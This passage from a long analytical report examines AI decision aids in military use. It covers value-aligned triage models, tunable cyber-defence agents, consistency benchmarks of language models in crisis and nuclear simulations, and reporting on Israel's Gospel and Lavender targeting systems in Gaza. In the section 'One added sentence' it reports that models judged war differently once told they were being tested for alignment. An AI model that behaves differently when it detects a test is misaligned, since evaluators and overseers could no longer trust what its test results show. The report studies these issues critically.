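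Untuned models also favour some options over others. Falcon chose the "high" option 61 per cent of the time before Hu and colleagues gave it any target. This is a good reason to set priorities explicitly, because a commander can inspect and question a stated priority more easily than one hidden in a model's training.

Cohn and colleagues calculated alignment by comparing the person's spread of answers with the AI's, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

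D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

P is the person's distribution, Q is the AI's, and M is the average of the two. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, so a lower D means closer alignment. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic favours the larger group of casualties 80 per cent of the time. D is 0.03 for an AI that favours it 60 per cent of the time and 0.28 for one that favours it 20 per cent of the time.

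An AI can match an expert perfectly on this measure and still disagree with them on individual cases. If a medic and an AI each favour the larger group in eight cases out of ten, their distributions are identical. But if they make their exceptions in different cases, they disagree on four of the ten.

### One accident, two orders of treatment

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. A language model with no target profile chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. The same model, set to favour patients with more moral merit, chose to treat the other person first.

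A later method makes the arithmetic behind such a choice visible. In Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Steerable Pluralism*, the language model does not pick an option. It scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and a simple formula then selects the option closest to the target profile. With two attributes, merit (m) and medical urgency (u), the distance is:

d = √[(m − m*)² + (u − u*)²]

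The starred values are the profile's targets. The scores below are invented. The urgency-led profile has targets of 0.2 for merit and 0.9 for urgency, and the merit-led profile has targets of 0.8 for merit and 0.6 for urgency.

| Treat first | Merit | Urgency | Distance from urgency-led profile | Distance from merit-led profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.10** | 0.76 |
| The person who intervened | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.86 | **0.22** |

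The first profile puts the thief first and the second puts the thief last, although the injuries and the scores are the same.

This rule selects the option closest to the profile, whereas a higher score always helps in the weighted sums described earlier. Suppose the thief's condition worsens, so that treating the thief first now scores 1.0 for urgency and treating the other person first scores 0.2. Under the merit-led profile, the distances become 0.81 and 0.41. Treating the thief first is now further from the profile because its urgency score exceeds the profile's by even more. Adams and colleagues note that developers can substitute a different formula, and they probably should for triage.

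### What military medical staff preferred

McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation. Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit. Personal safety is how much priority medics give to protecting themselves. "Search or stay" is whether medics prefer to look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have.

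The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each person's priorities, then chose the available AI profiles that matched those priorities best and worst. Participants saw decisions from the aligned system, the misaligned system and a baseline with no target profile. They rated their trust in each and said which they would delegate to.

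Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation (r) was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust in each case. If the scores and ratings followed bell curves, the better aligned of two randomly chosen decision-makers would get the higher trust rating about 57 per cent of the time.

Participants preferred the aligned system to the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices. This result looks much stronger than the correlation, partly because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. Medics also had to pick a system even if they would not have delegated the decision to either.

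The odds ratio means that each one-point rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent, or an 85 per cent chance to 94 per cent. McVay and colleagues do not say whether one point covers the whole scale or only a typical difference between systems, so the practical size of the effect is unclear.

The programme's target for its second phase was also 85 per cent, up from 60. Kitware first described this as the share of people who prefer an aligned system to a baseline. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes it as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. Asking people to choose between two AI systems cannot measure delegation, because they have no option to keep the decision themselves.

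Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people online a choice of three AI advisers, using everyday moral dilemmas, and let them reject all three. Participants did so 12 per cent of the time when choosing an adviser to consult on a new task, and 38 per cent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf, even though one adviser shared both their values and the decision those values favoured.

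Earlier In the Moment studies had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medical staff. A revised study found a link for the attribute measuring concern for the number of lives saved, but not for the one measuring concern for patients' later quality of life. After the researchers changed how they scored the attributes, alignment predicted trust for both. Changing the scoring after a weak result makes a chance finding more likely, so McVay and colleagues' separate result on four other attributes is important support. They also report that the profiles predicted how medics behaved in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated casualties.

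In the studies by Cohn and colleagues, participants did not know whether they were judging a person or a machine. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025 and told them about the AI only afterwards, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Hiding the source keeps opinions about AI out of the ratings, but the studies therefore measure trust in an unidentified decision-maker. Medics who know they are dealing with software may be less willing to delegate.

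### Why agreement is weak evidence of a good decision

The trust test compares the AI with the person judging it, so a medic with poor priorities will tend to trust an AI that shares them. Two of the four attributes, merit and affiliation, rank patients on non-medical grounds. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows medics to prioritize among wounded soldiers, including enemy soldiers, only for urgent medical reasons. An AI tuned to a medic who puts comrades first could therefore earn that medic's trust by recommending an unlawful order of treatment.

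Cohn and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that personalised systems may amplify individual biases. For instance, a system matched to a medic who cares strongly about quality of life may give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They want personal profiles to complement official medical standards without overriding them.

Tuning can also remove a useful check. Suppose a commander and a program each misjudge the lawfulness of ten strikes in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the program will disagree with nine of the commander's ten mistaken judgements, which gives the commander a reason to look again. A program that copies the commander's judgement perfectly will disagree with none of them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues cite research showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This tendency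 could add to the automation bias seen in other experiments.

People do not always want agreement, either. When participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* chose whom to ask about a dilemma, 40 per cent chose an adviser that used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite decision, making this the most common choice. Such an adviser might suit a commander who wants a plan challenged.

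Explanations may not restore the lost scrutiny. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) showed triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. When the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The paper concludes that explanations helped most when people already agreed. But in its statistical model, displayed explanations raised trust more among those who disagreed, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The study therefore does not establish whether an explanation can win over someone who disagrees, and it did not test whether explanations help people spot bad decisions.

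As with proportionality, legal and medical limits should apply before any ranking by personal profile. The software could also show which option would rank first under other profiles. With Adams and colleagues' method, this takes little extra computation, because the model scores the options once and the formula can then compare them with any profile. In the thief case, a medic could see that the recommendation depends entirely on how much moral merit should count, and a superior could rule that it should not count.

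### Cyber defence

Researchers have since applied the approach outside triage. For example, *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applies it to insurance. The programme's main new field is cyber defence, where protecting one thing can damage another. Wiping and restoring an infected server, for instance, keeps data safe but interrupts service for its users.

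Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested an adjustable defender on simulated networks. Its priorities were confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). The researchers left the trained defender as it was and blended its choices with those of a second policy that served the chosen priority:

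Chance of an action = (1 − α) × chance under the original policy + α × chance under the priority policy

The number α runs from 0 to 1, and an operator can change it without retraining the software. At 0, the defender never chose an action that served the priority, because the researchers had left the relevant servers out of its original goal. At 1, it chose such an action at almost every step but defended the rest of the network worse. This decline was small at first and grew steeply as α approached 1.

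Retraining the defender to favour the priority worked well on a network of 16 machines, where 91 per cent of its actions served the priority. Retraining had almost no effect on the largest networks, of up to 61 machines, but the blended version worked at every size.

The researchers also tried a version that switched to the priority policy only after an attacker hit an important server. It served the priority in about 52 per cent of steps, compared with 51 per cent for a constant α of 0.5, and it always reacted one step late.

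"Alignment score" has a different meaning here, the share of steps in which the software takes an action that serves the chosen priority. No human defenders took part, so the score measures how well the software follows its setting, not how well it matches an expert's judgement. An operator also cannot know in advance how large a loss a given setting will cause. The loss was greater when the attacker targeted the priority servers, so a value of α that worked well in rehearsal could lead to a larger loss against a different enemy.

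## Tests of whether models and people give consistent judgements

Software that follows a commander's priorities can still give different advice when an officer asks the same question twice. Consistency means giving the same judgement on cases that are alike in every relevant way. Researchers test it by repeating a case, rewording it, changing a detail that should not matter, or putting it to several judges and comparing their answers.

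Researchers first have to decide which details should not affect a judgement. One is the order in which a screen lists the options. International humanitarian law excludes others, since an investigator reviewing an attack may consider only the information available when the commander decided. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, therefore designed an experiment to test whether knowing the outcome sways laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. Researchers also have to vary the details that should affect a judgement, because a person or model that rejected every strike would be consistent but would not help a commander.

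### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two sets of answers match, but some matches happen by chance. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a model judges ten strikes twice, answering "approve" or "reject", and the two runs agree on eight of them. The observed disagreement is 0.2. If 10 of the 20 answers are approvals, the probability that two answers drawn at random differ is 2 × 10 × 10 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.53, or 0.62.

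If the runs still agree on eight strikes but only two of the 20 answers are approvals, the disagreement expected by chance falls to 0.19 and alpha drops to just below zero. A model that rejects strikes this often would reach about 80 per cent agreement by chance. Alpha also becomes unstable when almost all the answers are the same, so it helps to report the percentage agreement alongside it.

### The 2024 crisis simulation

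For *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five language models to advise a president during a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The models answered in their own words. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 possible pairs.

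The researchers scored each pair of answers with a program that represents each word by its meaning in context and matches it with the closest word in the other answer. The program gives a similarity of roughly 0 to 1, and the inconsistency score is 1 minus that number. The researchers calibrated the score on answers to general questions. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging words and sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping similar wording 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

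All five models' answers varied far more than differences in wording could explain. GPT-4's varied most, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million to speed up automated defences, and permission to use non-lethal force. Both plans are fairly restrained, but the score does not distinguish a pair like this from one in which one answer is to hold fire and the other is to shoot.

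Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Shrivastava and colleagues set it to zero for four of the models and tried 20 rewordings of the prompt. The answers still differed in meaning, by about as much as repeated answers to one prompt at a low temperature of 0.2. Changing the crisis, the countries and the model's role caused more variation. According to the paper's abstract, equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. In the results, this holds only for these larger changes, and for most models only against sampling at reduced temperatures. Even so, a headquarters could not make its software consistent just by turning off randomness, because two officers will rarely phrase a question identically.

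Newer models have superseded all five.

### Nuclear crises and later models

The largest later test comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the US military. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

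| Model, escalation scenarios | Alpha | All five answers the same | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.78 | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 47% | 21% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.66 | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3 | 0.65 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.62 | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.57 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 25% | 42% |

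Across all the models, the five answers were identical for 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Five identical answers is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its most likely answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would meet it on only 44 per cent of them. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times on 84 per cent of prompts, while the tested models did so on 67 per cent. The tested models must therefore have been highly consistent on some prompts and badly split on others. An officer could find the split ones by running a question several times, which would be more informative than a single confidently worded answer.

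Agreement depended heavily on the subject. All five answers matched on 65 per cent of prompts about arms control and 99 per cent of prompts about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, where the models' answer was nearly always no. DeepSeek's alpha on the nuclear weapons prompts was 0.00 even though its answers almost never varied, an example of the instability described above.

The order of the options sometimes affected the answers, although it should make no difference. In the arms control scenarios, which had two options, Llama picked whichever came second 65 per cent of the time. The effect was small in the escalation scenarios.

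It is harder to say whether the name of the country should affect a model's advice. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some openly threaten early use. The pattern may not hold for other models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tested older models on a wider range of foreign-policy choices, found that the models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

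### One added sentence

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors as either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Chupilkin ran each of the 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the whole set with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

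Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but adding it made civilian victims the largest influence on 12. This was mostly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the average weight on civilian victims barely changed.

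Chupilkin did not test a neutral added sentence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mentioning a test from that of mentioning human values. A model might reasonably treat the phrase as an instruction to be careful. The problem remains for a military buyer, because a model that detects a safety test may weigh the same facts differently from one answering a planning officer.

Consistency alone can be misleading. With the extra sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average score fell from 26.8 to 0.06. The model became extremely consistent, but only because it answered zero to almost everything, regardless of the forecasts.

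### Choosing targets over several turns

A small difference early in a crisis can grow as each side reacts to the other. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* used 14-turn simulations of an air conflict in which one model played all six countries. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on military sites, dual-use sites such as power stations, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

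Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its 30 runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The same scenario could therefore lead to a clear breach of the rule of distinction in one run but not in another. Changing only the name of the region, which was supposed to be irrelevant, had no significant effect on civilian strikes, but Gemini chose 1.8 times as many strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

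Expected civilian deaths per strike on a dual-use or civilian site rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The study gave each type of target a fixed death toll based on three past attacks, so the rise means the models shifted towards types with higher tolls. A single-decision test would miss this drift. All three models are now old, and real planning software would not normally list a refugee camp among the options, so the rates are weak evidence of how a fielded system would behave.

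*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests whether models in simulated nuclear crises do what they announce. Each turn, the model predicts its opponent's move, declares its own intentions and then acts, and the action may differ from the declaration. The model must also explain how its action fits its prediction. This makes contradictions easy to find, although writing the explanation may itself make the model more consistent.

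### How far experts disagree about the same strike

People disagree about hard military cases too, as the triage experts did. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, surveyed 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American civilians. Respondents considered two strikes, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base, where no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed, and gave the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept. The table leaves out people who answered "none" or "almost any number" instead of naming a number.

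| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Civilians | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

Suppose planners expect the headquarters strike to kill 40 people. On these figures, at least half of the officers would allow it and at least a quarter would not. Two officers picked at random would disagree between 38 and 50 per cent of the time.

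On average, individual academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the proportionality rule implies they should, so they were not simply guessing. The civilians did not reliably make this distinction. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), the judgements of 331 legal experts on targeted killings also responded to the relevant facts.

Statman and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant details affected judgements. Before asking for a judgement, they told some participants that the attack would kill 30 civilians, and this number influenced the academics and the civilian participants. The order of the two cases also affected the academics. The researchers found neither effect among the officers.

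Nationality explained more of the disagreement than expertise did. Officers with combat experience answered much like those without it, and philosophers answered much like lawyers. But American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their counterparts from other countries, and the Americans disagreed more among themselves.

In *Unreliable Protection*, the journal version of the study, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) conclude that the proportionality rule may not protect civilians reliably even when armies try to obey it. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the rule lacks a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths, which is the k in the earlier formula for a proportionality limit. The researchers had hoped experts would supply this coefficient, but the experts could not agree on one.

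Two Israeli legal scholars who replied to the 2019 report were less alarmed. Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes part of the disagreement to different estimates of what each strike would achieve, which a fuller intelligence file could bring closer together. Amichai Cohen argues that the rule protects civilians by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards, and that it was never meant to produce a number. If Cohen is right, consistency tests should check whether reviewers take the same steps on similar cases, as well as whether they reach the same answer.

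### Human players and models in the same war game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models using a war game that Shrivastava and colleagues later adapted. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and three GPT models simulated similar teams. Players could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

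"About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, but with only 48 human teams, they could have missed some sizeable differences. The newer models also matched the experts no better than the oldest model did. All three models were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets automatically.

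The models' simulated teams argued much less than real teams might. Lamparth and colleagues describe the simulated discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Making all the players pacifists or all of them aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. A commander who used such a simulation to anticipate disagreements among staff would probably see too few of them.

It remains unclear whether current models are less consistent than officers. Jensen and colleagues asked the same model the same question five times but collected no human answers. Statman and colleagues compared different people but did not ask any officer the same question again weeks later. A fair comparison would give models and officers the same cases more than once.

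Testing a model's consistency would cover only part of a targeting process. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that evaluators should test the model together with its data, its display, its users, the chain of command and the pace of work. A consistent model could still lead to inconsistent decisions if its users checked its advice carefully in the morning but accepted it without checking at night.

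### Consistent errors and useful disagreement

In the nuclear scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation. It also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers. Neither a model's consistency nor agreement among people proves that a judgement is correct. Experts can share a mistake, as Statman and colleagues point out, and a program that reads a wrong record, like the outdated entry for the school in Minab, will make the same error every time.

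Asking a model the same question several times reduces only random errors. Suppose a program identifies buildings correctly 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes vary randomly between runs. Taking the majority answer from five runs would raise its accuracy to 94 per cent. If the mistakes come from bad records, all five runs will repeat them and accuracy will stay at 80 per cent. The unanimous answers may also make a reviewer more confident in the wrong label.

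Human reviewers who disagree can expose such an error, as long as they do not all rely on the same record. Reviewers could write down their judgements separately before they confer, so that the more senior officer's view does not settle the matter at once. They would then have to say what they disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, such as who lives in a building, they can delay the strike and check again.

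If two officers agree on the facts but disagree about how many deaths a strike on the headquarters would justify, more intelligence will not settle the question. Unless a superior sets a common standard, whether the strike goes ahead may depend on which officer is on shift.

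## Reports on Israeli target-recommendation systems in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli commanders reportedly set a common limit on the number of civilians whom officers could put at risk in each strike. They introduced it on 7 October 2023, hours after a Hamas-led attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Officers then attacked thousands of targets, many of which they had found with the help of software.

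Two programs have attracted most of the attention. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, by most accounts, scores how likely each person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group.

Most of the public evidence comes from journalists' interviews. The first detailed accounts were +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), which covers Gospel, and its *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously. In December 2024, The Washington Post published Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), based on interviews with more than a dozen people, and The New York Times published Kingsley's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), an investigation based on dozens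 of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) give their own account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), last updated in October 2026.

### What the programs do

Gospel combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data to point analysts towards structures that may have a military use. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it reportedly identifies military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to make the population put pressure on Hamas.

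Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said on the record that Israel had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day in 2021. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the military attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it attacked between 100 and 125 a day.

The IDF now say that Gospel cannot generate targets on its own and only suggests where an analyst should look. In November 2023, their spokesperson said it "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The two statements are compatible if "targets" meant unverified leads in 2023, but then the output figures are weak evidence of how many verified targets the system helped to find. RUSI, a British defence institute, doubted early on that even Israel had a system as sophisticated and autonomous as the reports suggested.

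Lavender learns from data on known militants, then searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. Human Rights Watch believes it uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which the program learns from examples of suspected members but has no confirmed examples of civilians. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses, which many civilians also do during a war.

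The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being in it is not enough to make someone a target. Firmer evidence of scoring comes from a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants. The officer said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Three people also described the scores to The Washington Post.

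### From data to strike

According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. An officer checked only that an alleged junior fighter was male, often by listening to the person's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, then alerted an officer when the person appeared to be at home. If the estimated number of civilians in the building was within the limit, the air force could bomb it. It usually dropped unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones for more important people.

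Under the IDF's written procedure, an analyst independently examines the basis for a system's suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that attack.

The table sets the main figures from +972 Magazine beside the military's position and the later investigations.

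| | +972 Magazine's sources | Israeli military | Later reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked by Lavender | Up to 37,000 | Denies that a kill list exists | Three officers told Kingsley that a listing alone confirmed someone as a militant in some units |
| Error rate | About 10%, from a check of several hundred names | Says the tools reduce errors, but gives no rate | The Washington Post reports an audit that found one language program less accurate than a human officer |
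| Time per review | About 20 seconds for a junior target | Requires an independent examination by an analyst | Three minutes to five hours, but at times only a check that the target was male |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior target | 15 or 20 | Requires an individual assessment of each strike | An order of 7 October 2023 allowed up to 20, and the limit for most junior targets fell to 10 in November |

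### The dispute over seconds of review

Kahn and colleagues cite The Washington Post in saying that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", but the Post's evidence is more mixed. It reported that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. It also reported that the military cut the human-derived intelligence required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction. One of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male, which +972 Magazine's source said took 20 seconds.

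Practice seems to have differed between units, according to at least eight officers who spoke to Kingsley. Some said they would confirm someone as a militant only after overhearing the person talk about their role in Hamas's armed wing. The military told Kingsley that accepting a listing in Lavender was never its policy, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on it alone.

The Post's range also leaves the typical review time unknown. The newspaper reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 were on duty at any moment, vetting 37,000 names would take them less than a day at three minutes each, or 77 days at five hours each.

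### What the threshold does to the error rate

A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 people implies that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The number of deaths cannot be calculated from this, because nobody has published how many people on the list the military attacked. The error rate also came from a small sample. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would put the number wrongly marked between about 2,400 and 5,000.

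A bigger doubt is whether the 10 per cent error rate ever applied to a list of 37,000 people. If it did, the list contained 33,300 real members. +972 Magazine gives an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but the list would still have had to include nearly everyone in both groups. It seems more likely that intelligence staff checked a shorter list and that officers later lowered the threshold. A senior officer called B. told +972 Magazine that the list peaked at 37,000, that the number depended on "where you set the bar", and that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets.

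The figures below are invented, but show how this could happen.

| Threshold | Names on the list | Wrong names | Error rate, whole list | Error rate, names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Middle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| Loose | 37,000 | 9,000 | 24% | 41% |

If staff test the system at the middle setting and find it 90 per cent accurate, an officer who then moves to the loose setting may still believe that the error rate is 10 per cent. But the move adds 17,000 people, of whom about two in five are not members. The system would also look excellent by another common measure, because with 2.3 million residents and 30,000 members, the loose setting correctly leaves out 99.6 per cent of non-members.

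The check reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government, police and civil defence. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. A civil defence worker could count as a correct result by that measure and still be a civilian in law.

### Software errors, command choices and thin review

Civilians can die in large numbers even when the military has identified the right person. On 10 October 2023, a strike killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, along with 20 members of his extended family. According to +972 Magazine, the army did not approve general reliance on Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, so the orders of 7 October, which raised the limit to 20 civilians and made warning shots optional, are much more relevant to this strike. Nine years earlier, the military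 had warned the neighbours and fired a small projectile at al-Najjar's home before destroying it, and nobody died.

Commanders chose the limit. In earlier wars with Hamas, according to Kingsley, officers often had to conclude that a strike would harm no civilians before approving it. They could sometimes risk harming up to five, and only rarely ten or more. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said that a strike expected to harm 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The Israeli military acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules had changed, and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnel network and militants' efforts to hide among civilians.

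+972 Magazine's sources say that they did not judge proportionality case by case for junior targets, which the military denies. The ceiling of 20 deaths does not by itself prove the sources' claim, since officers could still have decided that 12 deaths were too many for one junior fighter.

Other deaths seem to have resulted from bad data. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a target who had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. In these cases the software makes the error, and a reviewer who checks only that the person is male will not catch it. Checking a recent photograph or a second source might reveal that he is the wrong man.

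Estimates of how many people were in a building could also be badly wrong. Officers commonly assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as people in the surrounding area, which they judged from phone use. On 16 November 2023, a strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house, where 16 people had lived before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood had stayed, the model would have predicted four people inside. Two survivors told Kingsley that there were 52 and that at least 42 died. A limit on civilian deaths cannot work when the estimate is that inaccurate. The military was also unlikely to notice such errors because, according to 11 officers, it rarely counted the civilian dead after strikes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

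Command decisions partly explain the thin review. +972 Magazine's sources say the army asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, automation bias is a poor explanation for what they did. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment tended to reject AI recommendations, but they were free to do so.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with human rules rather than malfunctioning machines. The evidence on permitted deaths supports this, but the errors involving phones support it less well. The software also made the permissive rules matter more, because with fewer targets, officers would have had fewer chances to use the higher limit on permitted deaths. In 2014 and 2021, the air force struck 100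 to 200 targets a day and ran out of worthwhile ones. In 2023 it used up much of its pre-war list within days, and Gospel helped to refill it.

### How far anonymous testimony reaches

The sources had good reason to withhold their names. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, according to The Washington Post. Several sources described their own conduct unflatteringly. B. admitted to having had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". But not all of them were critics of the system. B. also said that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

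Testimony of this kind is good evidence that a practice existed in some units, particularly when separate investigations find it. It cannot show how common the practice was, because readers don't know which units the sources served in or how many colleagues worked differently. Readers also can't tell whether the same person spoke to more than one newspaper. The Guardian's coverage of Lavender adds less confirmation than a separate investigation would, because +972 Magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

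The sources' accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war. Others said the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and that the tracking programs did not include everyone it had marked until some weeks later. The number of people who died because of Lavender depends heavily on which account is right.

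The evidence for the permitted-casualty limits is stronger than the evidence for the 10 per cent error rate. Kingsley's team verified the military orders with officers familiar with them, while the error rate comes from people describing an unpublished internal check. The military's account, like the American doctrine discussed earlier, describes the rules but not how well units followed them.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

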